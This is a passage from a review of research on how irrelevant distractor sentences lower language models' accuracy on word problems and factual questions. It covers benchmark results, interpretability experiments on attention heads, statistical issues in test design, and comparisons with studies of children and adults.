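In another experiment, the models worked as *agents*, planning over several steps and calling tools such as a search function and a calculator. This improved results on clean problems, but with any of the three kinds of noise, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on whatever a tool returns, carry errors from one step into the next, and run further searches based on them. This is plausible, but they didn't test these causes separately.

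Models also reasoned for longer and did worse when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer responses, so the models probably spent the extra tokens deciding whether the similar text was useful. As with the fruit questions, the extra reasoning could be a result of the confusion rather than its cause.

For Qwen3-4B with hard negatives, reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the average from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the source with the useful information raised it slightly further, to 33.4.

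### What it means when a model mentions the distractor

A reasoning model often mentions the distractor in its working, but a mention alone doesn't show that the distractor caused a wrong answer. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, counted such mentions in models that take pictures as well as text. Their Distract-Bench test has 506 problems about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images. For most of the images, GPT-5.5 planned a true but irrelevant detail, an image generator added it, and people checked that the answer stayed the same.

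One study compared reasoning models with the base models they were built on, or with versions that don't reason at length. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points when the pictures contained distractors, and five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. Blurring and otherwise degrading the same 506 pictures did not produce a similar gap, so the reasoning models were not simply worse at handling altered images.

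Most of the reasoning models also mentioned the distractor more often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned it in 19.0% of its answers, and four of the five models built on it did so in 21.9% to 31.4%. The fifth, Vision-R1, mentioned it at the same rate as the base model but still lost 11.1 points. Every model mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

Mentioning a distractor in a wrong answer is weak evidence that the distractor caused the error. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL answered about 410 of the 506 problems correctly and mentioned the distractor in 32.2% of those answers, or about 132. It also mentioned the distractor in 67.7% of its 96 wrong answers, or about 65, so about two thirds of the answers that mentioned the distractor were right. Without distractors, the model failed about 76 of the problems, so adding distractors increased the number of wrong answers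 by only about 20. Many of the 65 wrong answers that mentioned the distractor were probably to problems the model would have failed anyway.

A model that cannot solve a problem may go through everything in the picture, in which case its difficulty causes both the mention of the distractor and the error. A model may also mention a detail only to dismiss it, as Opus 4 did when it listed the percentages about the games and answered 2. A distractor can also cause an error without being mentioned. R1 once made an error about the domain of a function in a problem that ended with advice to save 20% of one's earnings. Its final solution doesn't mention savings, though the error may have had nothing to do with the advice.

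The steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) gives an example in which researchers scattered stray words through a problem about packing 48 doughnuts equally into 4 boxes. Mistral-7B correctly answered 12, then wrote working in which 4 × 4 = 16 and 16 / 4 = 12. Reasoning models write their working before the answer, so it has more opportunity to influence the answer, but the order alone doesn't prove that it does. A stronger test would remove the distractor from the working, let the model continue, and check whether the answer changes.

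### Results from the second half of 2026

No one seems to have published distractor tests yet of the strongest models released in late 2026. Available results suggest that a single, plainly irrelevant sentence now does little harm to strong models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lost at most two points on the NoOp clauses that an audit accepted as irrelevant.

The subject of the surrounding text also seems to matter little in *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about real-world networks in very long inputs. Across five kinds of distractor text, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 41% and 50%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored between 72% and 88%. Gemini did best with essays, but no two kinds of text produced significantly different scores after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 60% as the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, but this drop was not statistically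 significant either. Every input in these comparisons contained distractor text, so the results don't show how accurate the models would be without it.

Distractors that suggest a different way of solving the problem still cause errors. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on arithmetic, analogies and questions about chains of facts. Adding more distractors hurt performance most on analogies, where each one gave examples of another possible rule. Distractors that closely resembled the problem lowered accuracy on arithmetic and especially on analogies, but not on the chains of facts, where the names in the question identify the right chain. The apple and orange fit this pattern, since a model can use a probability in a calculation but not a remark about philosophy.

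Plausible false trails through several documents may also still mislead these models. On *CRiT-QA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 52.8 on questions that need two steps and 36.1 on those that need four. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right answer to 44.9% of the two-step questions and 40.7% of the four-step ones. The four-step questions also come with more distracting paragraphs, but the extra steps could account for some or all of both declines.

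## What an irrelevant sentence changes inside a model

If a model's weights are public, researchers can study why a distractor misled it by examining the computation behind its answer. Even a full chain of thought can't settle that question. Researchers record the numbers passing through the network, change some of them during a run, and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments have found that irrelevant text can lead a model to plan the wrong calculation, make words from the text more probable as answers, or weaken the model's support for the right answer.

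### Layers, heads and patching

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. Each layer uses the lists to compute an update for every token, then adds it to that token's list. This running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model uses the total at the final token to give every possible next token a score, called its *logit*. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

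Within a layer, only the *attention heads* move information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones, then passes on a mix of their information in those proportions. A large weight doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, so researchers also intervene on the model's internal state. *Ablation* sets a head's output to zero. *Activation patching* copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another.

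Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, patched between pairs of simple problems with the same numbers. In one pair, somebody with 5 items either buys 3 more or eats 3, so the answers are 8 and 2. They ran the model on the "eats" problem with the state of one layer copied from the "buys" problem, and measured how far the answer moved from 2 towards 8:

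patching effect = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

The score is the logit of 8 minus the logit of 2, and the source is the "buys" problem. An effect of 1 means the model responds as if it had been given the source problem, and 0 means the copied state made no difference. In Llama-3-8B, the choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the form of the problem and then computes. They suggested that lower accuracy on altered problems, including those with distractors, might come mainly from arithmetic errors.

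### Four stages in a word problem

Qu and Gomes divide the process into four stages. They use the longer problems of GSM-Symbolic and test mainly Llama-3.3-70B. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to find how much she makes a day.

| Stage | Result for Janet's problem | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracting the problem | A daily supply, two amounts used, a price, and an unknown income | 22 |
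| Planning the operations | (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u* | 36 |
| Binding the numbers | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computing | 18 | 80 |

The researchers found the boundaries by comparing the residual streams of many problems at the point just before the answer. At layers 22 and 36, the streams for problems from different templates suddenly became less alike. At layer 40, so did the streams for problems from the same template, which differ only in their names and numbers.

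To learn what had changed, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a particular fact from the residual stream. Before layer 22, a probe could detect with 78% accuracy whether the problem contained a story word such as "ducks", but at layer 22 its accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing. The numbers became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy, and the final answer gradually became readable after that, with 93% accuracy at layer 80. These results come from problems the model solved without written working. It solves only 24% of the problems that way, so they were presumably among the easier ones.

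No probe could identify the planning stage, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes therefore paired each problem with a version that needed one more operation. They copied the internal state of the whole question from the shorter version into the longer one, then let the model write its working. The patching effect was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36. Changing the question's state made little difference at layer 36 because most of the information that determines the operations had already passed to the tokens of the working. When the two versions differed only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39 and fell to 0.26 at layer 40. The model therefore seems to take the operations from the question at an earlier layer than it takes the numbers.

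### Separating the clause's meaning from its numbers

Apple has not released its original NoOp clauses, so Qu and Gomes made their own. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. Each NoOp clause has a matching filler control, and a second filler contains no digits. The table shows Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy as a percentage.

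| Added clause | With written working | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 24.1 |
| Filler without digits | 94.1 | 23.7 |
| Filler with the same numbers | 89.8 | 17.4 |
| NoOp clause | 78.0 | 14.0 |

When the model writes out its working, the NoOp clause lowers its score by 17 points. The digit-free filler lowers it by about 1, so extra length explains almost none of the drop. The filler with numbers lowers it by 5, which leaves about 12 points for the meaning of the clause. When the model answers without working, the filler with numbers accounts for almost 7 of the 10 points lost, so most of the drop comes from the presence of another number.

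Qu and Gomes then took 346 pairs in which the model solved the filler version but failed the NoOp version. They copied the model's state on the filler question into the NoOp run, one layer at a time, and let the model write out its reasoning. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the correct answer (a patching effect of 1.00). By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 0.10.

The complete rescue in early layers is unsurprising, because replacing the whole question at the start amounts to asking the filler question instead. The more informative result is that the rescue stops between layers 22 and 36, where the choice of operations also stops responding to patching, and before layer 40, where the model takes in the numbers. Qu and Gomes conclude that the clause corrupts the plan, so that the model chooses a step that uses the distractor and then carries it out. This counts against Cheng and colleagues'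 suggestion that such failures are mainly arithmetic errors, at least for NoOp clauses. However, the pairs come from only 25 templates, so the result rests on about 25 different clauses.

### Doubling and removing heads

To find the heads involved, Qu and Gomes looked at 720 failures in which the model's working used the distractor's number. In each failure, they found the first sentence containing that number and measured how each head's attention to the NoOp clause affected the probability of the sentence's first token. Between layers 23 and 36, they found 163 heads that made this token more likely and 134 that made it less likely.

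They then doubled the output of these heads on NoOp problems the model had failed, and separately removed the heads on clean problems it had solved.

| Heads | Failures corrected by doubling | Clean problems still solved after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 134 opposing the distractor | 51% | 47% |
| 163 favouring the distractor | 33% | 6% |
| All 297 | 45% | 2% |
| Random heads from other layers | 19% | 98% |

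The 51% compares with 19% for random heads, so the gain from choosing the 134 opposing heads is about 32 points. The model had failed every problem in this test, so no change could lower its score, and some of the failures were probably close calls that almost any disturbance could turn into successes. The random heads also came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the comparison suggests that something in those layers matters but doesn't show that the chosen heads matter more than their neighbours.

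Qu and Gomes report the effect of doubling only on failures, so we don't know how many right answers it would make wrong. About 22% of the NoOp problems were failures, and correcting 51% of them would raise accuracy from 78% to about 89%. If doubling made one in seven of the originally right answers wrong, that gain would disappear.

The 33% for the heads that favour the distractor is also awkward. If the two groups simply had opposite effects, strengthening these heads should have made the failures worse. Qu and Gomes reply that they chose the heads by their direct effect on a single token, whereas doubling changes everything the heads do throughout the solution. This is reasonable, but it means that the labels "opposing" and "favouring" describe only a small part of what the heads do.

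Removing heads gives stronger evidence. Removing 297 random heads hardly affected performance on clean problems, while removing the 297 chosen ones left the model almost unable to solve them. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were missing, read 60 failures from each condition. They classed 91% of the failures without the chosen heads as planning errors, compared with 10% of those without the random heads. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, so covering the whole city takes 5,572 minutes. Without the random heads, the model chose the right operations but made an arithmetic error and answered 5,570. Without the chosen heads, it worked out the time per mile but never multiplied by 42, and answered 398.

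A head can be necessary for planning without containing the plan. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head in Qwen2.5-7B that the model needs for adding and subtracting times. Restoring the head's normal state after ablation repaired 82% of the damage. Copying its state from an addition problem into a subtraction problem made the addition problem's answer more probable, but copying from another subtraction problem raised the probability of that problem's answer slightly more. The head was therefore carrying general information about its prompt, not a specific instruction to add. Qu and Gomes transferred the state of whole questions between prompts but didn't apply this test to individual heads.

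Correcting failures also worked much less well in the two smaller models tested. In Gemma-2-9B, doubling the opposing heads corrected 31% of failures and doubling the favouring heads corrected 37%, compared with 22% for random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the figures were 26%, 24% and 21%, with margins of error of 8 or 9 points, so there is no clear effect. In both models, the rescue by patching still ended in the planning layers, and removing the chosen heads again ruined performance on clean problems, so there is better evidence for where the failure occurs than for how to correct it.

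### Words that gain because they are present

A distractor can affect a model's output even if it contains no number and has no connection with the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* reports that a token becomes more probable simply because it has already appeared in the prompt, an effect the paper calls *contextual entrainment*. If the word "Promotion" comes before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer. In five models with up to 13 billion parameters, words like this typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and adding them to the prompt could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

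Even after such a rise, the word may still rank far from the top. On questions about capital cities, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the distracting word 1,757th on average without the added sentence and 38th with it. The right answer stayed first throughout. So entrainment can be strong without causing errors, and a test that counts only wrong answers would miss it.

The added sentence sometimes helps. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the same model favoured "love" and "football" as continuations. When the prompt followed a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the model favoured "Spanish".

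For capital cities, a search found that 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads were behind the effect. Turning off those heads returned the distracting word to an average rank of 1,290th. Searches on other kinds of fact found different sets of heads, so the paper concluded that the heads are specific to each kind. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) repeated the search in the same model with 19 kinds of relation and found that many heads recurred across them. One shared set of 80 heads worked about as well on average as sets chosen separately for each relation.

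However, suppressing entrainment doesn't fully restore accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put true but irrelevant statements before factual questions, which lowered average accuracy across six models from 77.5% to 60.7%. Turning off a shared set of 2–4% of the attention heads roughly halved entrainment, but accuracy with the added statements rose only to 64.5%. Turning off the same number of random heads left entrainment unchanged. Turning off a separate set of heads for each kind of fact almost eliminated entrainment, yet accuracy rose only to 62.1%. This also lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on questions without an added statement, so damage from the ablation may have hidden part of the benefit. The results still suggest that added text does more than make its own words more likely.

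### Why the right answer loses support

Entrainment explains how a wrong word's logit rises, but the right word's logit can also fall. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The researchers put different texts before the prompt and measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed.

| Text before the prompt | Change for "Berlin" |
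|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about Munich contradicts the right answer, so it isn't a valid distractor. "Computers are useful" clearly is a valid distractor, yet it cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third, relative to a word whose logit hasn't changed. The longer sentence about computers cuts them to a tenth. Short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it by about 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

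Kukreja and colleagues also used a name-tracking task. One prompt starts with the irrelevant sentence "Springs compress under load." Mary and John then go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model must name the person who gets it. The answer is "Mary". In the pronoun tests, the distractor introduces a second person whose pronoun the model may repeat. Here both people are in the clean problem and the distractor mentions nobody, so any harm it does can't come from the model confusing a new person with one already in the problem.

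*Intrusion heads* are attention heads that attend to irrelevant text and give less direct support to the right answer when that text is present. Researchers searched for them separately on factual questions, name tracking and four other tasks, using four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. In every model, the top ten heads for each task included at least nine of the ten found on factual questions. This overlap suggests that irrelevant text has a general effect, not one specific to tracking people.

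The distractor lowers the logit of "Berlin" mainly by reducing the support that the intrusion heads pass on from the rest of the prompt, mostly from the question itself. The information these heads read from the irrelevant text raises the logits of related words but has little direct effect on the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, an older model included in some of the tests, the heads' support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of this came directly from the irrelevant text. One contributing factor is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so attention to computers leaves less for Germany.

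Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten intrusion heads per model from attending to the context when producing an answer. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks: GSM-IC, GSM-DC, questions that combine two Wikipedia passages, and medical questions about a research abstract. On GSM-IC, for example, Mistral-7B scored 66% on clean problems, 38% with a distractor and 51% with a distractor and the heads masked. Masking preserved most of the benefit of a helpful sentence, because the researchers did not mask the heads most involved in finding answers in the context.

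There are two reasons to treat the 57% with caution. Kukreja and colleagues didn't try masking ten random heads on these four tasks, so there is no equivalent of the 19% in Qu and Gomes's test. The benefit was also uneven. On the two-passage questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 18% to 47% with eight irrelevant paragraphs but stayed at 44% with four.

Masking the heads also has little effect on the kind of question the researchers used to choose them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, and masking restored only 0.009 of that. Most of the improvement on the longer tasks must therefore come from something other than a direct repair of this loss.

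In another test, copying the model's entire state at the last token from a clean run recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. The state was copied at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has nearly finished computing the next token. This is close to copying the clean answer, so the high recovery is weak evidence of where the interference begins.

Intrusion heads and entrainment heads seem to be different. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. The two sets also share no heads, but that alone is weak evidence, since two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average.

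### The models behind these results

These experiments require access to a model's internal state, so all of them use models with public weights, which were old by late 2026. The largest model in Qu and Gomes's study dates from 2024. Most of the work on entrainment and intrusion uses models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the main results comes from a model trained to reason at length. Many of the models also lacked training in following instructions, which made a large difference in Liu and Chu's study. There, a true but irrelevant statement lowered the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%, but lowered the accuracy of the instruction-trained version only from 79.2% to 73.0%.

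Larger models can be less affected by some kinds of irrelevant text and more affected by others. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared seven related models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement about the question raised the logit of its wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. The boost from a single random word grew from 0.82 in the smallest to 1.97 in the largest. All seven models are small by current standards, and it is unknown whether either trend continues in the leading models.

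### A shortcut, a wrong plan or interference

The accounts can all be right because they describe different kinds of distractor. A NoOp clause includes a number and an apparent reason to use it, while "Computers are useful" has neither and seems only to interfere with an answer the model would otherwise give.

When Llama-3.3-70B wrote out its working, the NoOp clause lowered its score by 17 points, while filler containing the same numbers lowered it by 5. If the model were simply using every number in the text, the filler would have done as much damage, so the model was therefore responding to what the clause meant. When it had to answer immediately, the two effects differed by only about 3 points, which makes a crude rule or interference a more plausible explanation in that setting.

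Qu and Gomes use the four stages to reconcile orderly problem solving with the failures that led Mirzadeh and colleagues to speak of pattern matching. But a model could go through all four stages and still choose its plan by matching the abstracted problem to solutions from its training. Knowing that the plan forms by layer 36 doesn't tell us how the model chose it.

Patching also can't show whether a changed plan is a mistake. A reader who decided that Oliver's small kiwis shouldn't count would plan an extra subtraction and then do the arithmetic correctly. A model that made the same judgement would probably show the same change in its planning layers as a model that was misled. The dispute over whether NoOp clauses are fair is about how to read the question, so measurements inside the model can't resolve it.

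Interference shows most clearly that distraction does not prove pattern matching. A model can have a working method for recalling capitals or tracking Mary and John and still give a wrong answer because unrelated text has weakened that method's output. Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between competence and performance allows for this case. Entrainment could similarly make a model repeat the latest pronoun in a story only because that word has just appeared, without any rule about pronouns.

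## What a failed or a passed test can prove

Interference, a misread question and a crude shortcut can all lead to the same score, so what a distractor test proves depends on how well its design separates these causes. The table compares seven tests by whether people checked that the distractors were valid, whether the testers controlled for the extra length, whether people took the test, and whether anyone sorted the errors by cause.

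| Test | Task | Distractor | Validity checked by people | Length controlled | Taken by people | Errors classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Reading | False answer sentence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| RUFF | Pronouns | Second person with another pronoun | Yes, by two annotators | No | Yes, by the same two | Yes |
| GSM-IC | Arithmetic | Sentence, usually about another person | Yes | No | No | Examples only |
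| GSM-NoOp | Arithmetic | Clause about the objects counted | Not reported | No | No | Examples only |
| Qu and Gomes's NoOp set | Arithmetic | Clause about the objects counted | Yes, by one person | Yes | No | Partly |
| GSM-DC | Synthetic arithmetic | Quantities outside the solution | Guaranteed by the graph | No | No | Yes, by a program |
| Rajeev and colleagues' set | Mathematics | Sentence that fits any problem | Yes | No | No | Examples only |

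None of the seven tests has all four features. People took the reading and pronoun tests, but neither test has a filler control. Qu and Gomes used a filler control, but they have no human scores to compare with the model's. GSM-NoOp has the fewest of the four features, though it led to the boldest conclusion about reasoning.

### How many independent items a test has

A tester has to show that an accuracy drop is larger than chance would produce before trying to explain it. Large tests can be misleading because many of their items come from the same templates. A model that gets one version of a problem about kiwis wrong will probably get the next version wrong too, so the second error adds little information.

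Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same template. ρ is 0 when the items are independent and 1 when a model gets either every version of a template right or every version wrong. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

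Suppose a test has 1,000 items from 100 templates, so *m* is 10, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the test is about as precise as one with 182 independent items (1,000 / 5.5). If a model scores 80%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 independent items.

Generating more versions of each template adds little certainty, so a tester who wants more certainty has to write more templates. GSM-Symbolic has 50 versions of each of 100 templates. With ρ = 0.5, those 5,000 items give about as much information as 196 independent items, and no number of versions could raise that figure above 200 (100 / 0.5).

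The calculation applies to a single accuracy score. A comparison between clean and altered problems can be more precise if both come from the same templates, because a hard template lowers both scores. The uncertainty then depends on how much the drop in accuracy varies between templates. It probably varies a lot for NoOp clauses, since each template has its own clause and some clauses are fairer than others.

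Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied this reasoning to part of Mirzadeh and colleagues' study. They tested changed names and numbers, not NoOp clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that models did worse on the 5,000 GSM-Symbolic problems than on the 100 original GSM8K problems behind them, and took this as a sign that the models don't really reason. Długosz and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 of the 25 models, all with public weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. For each model they fitted the formula

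log odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × variant + *u*

"Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a version with new names and numbers. The term *u* represents how hard each template is. The number of interest is *b*, the effect of changing the names and numbers. The estimate of its uncertainty comes from refitting the formula to 2,000 new samples of whole templates.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The count is not corrected for testing 20 models, which would produce one false positive on average if none had really changed. It also depends on the method, since an earlier version of the analysis found two more. However, the other 12 models may also have got worse. The comparison has only one original problem per template, so it could easily miss a drop of a few points.

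Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contain larger numbers. At the point where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points lower in the new problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range didn't increase significantly. To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a score:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*), added up over every whole number *n* written in digits

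A problem containing 16, 3, 4 and 2 scores about 2.6, and changing the 16 to 160 raises the score to 3.6. With γ added to the formula, the new versions no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight models. Larger numbers therefore seem to account for half of the significant changes, although a more complicated formula can also make an effect lose significance by adding uncertainty.

These results weaken the evidence from changed names and numbers, but they don't directly affect the evidence from NoOp clauses, where the drops were much larger and both sets of problems came from the same templates.

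### Controls for competing explanations

Even a statistically reliable drop in accuracy has several possible causes. If the model is using a shortcut, it should give particular wrong answers, and those answers should change when the tester moves the cue. A model that names the last person mentioned should recover when that person is mentioned first. A model that uses every number should do as badly when a neutral sentence contains the same numbers as the distractor. Llama-3.3-70B did better with the neutral sentence in Qu and Gomes's test.

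An ambiguous distractor should affect people as well. The best control is to give the altered problems to people who haven't seen the clean versions, and to keep only the problems for which nearly everyone reaches the original answer. Asking people whether a clause is relevant is weaker, because the question draws their attention to the clause. Asking another language model is weaker still because, as in the NoOp audit, that model may share the tested model's mistakes.

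Qu and Gomes's two fillers, one with digits and one without, separate the effect of length from that of an extra number.

Interference is harder to detect from outside, but a tester can check for it by having the model first rewrite the problem without the irrelevant material, then solve the rewritten version. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) reports such a test with Llama-2-70B-chat on GSM-IC. Rewriting raised accuracy by about 12% with randomly chosen distractors and 10% with distractors on the problem's topic. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences gave no consistent improvement, whereas Shi and colleagues had seen a modest gain from a similar instruction with a different model.

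Nobody told the model which sentence to delete, so it must often have recognised the distractor. Its errors on those problems are poor evidence that it couldn't distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Part of the gain could still come from the second pass over the problem. Having the model also rewrite problems without distractors would show how much.

Harder arithmetic can also be mistaken for distraction if the altered problems contain different numbers. The simplest precaution is to keep the relevant numbers the same in both versions. A tester can also have the model write a program, then run it to do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues did this with the eight models whose accuracy had changed. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the change persisted when they reworded the solved examples in the prompt, but disappeared when the examples were programs. They concluded that phi-2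 probably had trouble with the calculations rather than the reasoning.

The required answer format can also cause failures. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply, and many of its answers were empty. An automatic scorer would count each empty answer as a mathematical error. Testers can catch this problem by reading a sample of the failures and by trying several formats on both the clean and the altered problems.

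For five of the eight models, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in any of the four alternative formats. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the change remained significant when the examples were only reworded, but not when they first listed the given quantities and the goal. This suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. They inferred all these causes from scores and answers, without examining the models' internal states. A change that disappears in a new format may only mean that the model is sensitive to format.

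### Irrelevant numbers in children's and adults' problems

Psychologists were adding irrelevant numbers to word problems long before language models could solve them. Their studies provide a human baseline, which most of the tests in the table lack, although people and models have rarely worked on the same problems.

Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language*, tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race and 248 drop out, and the pupil works out how many finish. In the version with a distractor, the contestants come from 10 different countries. Each pupil solved 16 word problems with an irrelevant number and 16 without. The two versions of a calculation had slightly different stories, and Hickendorff varied which story went with which version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

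| Grade | One step, clean | One step, extra number | Two steps, clean | Two steps, extra number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 58.1 |
| All | 48.8 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 32.2 |

The extra number lowered the average by 3.8 points on one-step problems and 3.4 on two-step problems. Each drop is about 0.1 standard deviations, small compared with the differences between pupils. The effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.42) in an analysis that, like Długosz and colleagues' formula, allowed for differences in difficulty between problems. But scores fell in every grade and for both kinds of problem, so a small real effect seems more likely than none. Hickendorff suggests that Dutch pupils may cope well because their lessons include many realistic situations.

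Other studies found clearer effects. Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, found that irrelevant information made 140 eighth-graders less accurate on problems modelled on an American national assessment. *The effect of an irrelevant number and language consistency*, a Czech study from 2022, compared groups of sixth-graders matched for ability. An irrelevant number made problems harder, especially when the wording also suggested the wrong operation. Mostafavi (2024), in *The effect of irrelevant numbers and language compatibility*, found that 70 Iranian sixth-graders did better without irrelevant numbers.

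Irrelevant numbers seem to lower performance more than irrelevant words. In *Inhibition and math problem solving in the primary school years*, Ng (2019) gave 134 eleven-year-olds math problems with zero, one or three irrelevant details, which either contained numbers or didn't. Details without numbers did not measurably lower performance. One irrelevant number did, and three lowered it no further. Mostafavi relates this to "number-grabbing", a habit in which pupils look for numbers and a hint about what to do with them. A pupil who has already used one wrong number will usually get the answer wrong, so two more make little difference. Llama-3.3-70B similarly lost more accuracy to a filler with digits than to one without.

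Educated adults are much harder to distract. In *When Does the Story Matter?*, Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues (2021) tested university students on problems such as one about Jane, a wristwatch model, who has 2 photoshoots of 3 hours each and puts nail polish on 5 fingers before work. The 5 was chosen to tempt students to add 2 and 3 instead of multiplying them. In the first experiment, with 205 students, the 5 caused no more errors than a 4 did. In the second, 359 students made errors on 5.4% of the multiplication problems with a number and 4.6% of those that said "some fingers" instead. The difference was only just statistically significant, and a second analysis favoured the number having no effect.

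The students rarely made the error that the 5 was meant to cause, which was adding when the problem called for another operation. Across both experiments, Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues could classify 1,463 errors, and only 18 were of this kind. However, the study left out everyone who had solved fewer than half of the problems, 40 people in the first experiment and 64 in the second. That may have removed those who were easiest to distract.

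A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a distracted model can't reason, because failing to reason on one occasion is different from being unable to. If a drop were enough, it would also prove that Muth's eighth-graders can't reason. A child who grabs numbers isn't reasoning about the story at that moment, but may solve the problem properly when a teacher asks what the extra number is for.

Someone who knows how to solve a problem can also have a shortcut that sometimes leads them to the wrong answer. For example, if Bill has 20 marbles, five more than John, the word "more" suggests adding, but John has 15. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* describes an experiment indicating that even adults who solve such problems have to suppress a rule of adding when they see "more" and subtracting when they see "less".

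It is less clear whether distractors make a test a better measure of reasoning. In *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016) found that, among 701 second-graders, nonverbal reasoning (seeing patterns and relations without words) predicted success only on problems with irrelevant information. This suggests that distractors force children to reason about problems they could otherwise solve by habit. But among Hickendorff's older pupils, nonverbal reasoning was as closely related to success on problems without distractors as on problems with them.

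Distractors also mislead people, but that doesn't excuse the models' errors. When people and models read the same paragraphs in AddOneSent, the models lost more than eight times as many points. Whatever the cause, the models were much less reliable readers than people were.

### When a pass is informative

A model can pass a distractor test without doing what the test is meant to require. The first-pronoun rule answers every RUFF item correctly because the correct pronoun always comes first. A model may also have trained on similar items, as BiDAF did when it learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. Or the distractor may be too easy. A pupil could solve the cycling problem by noticing "dropped out" and subtracting the two three-digit numbers, without considering whether the 10 countries matter.

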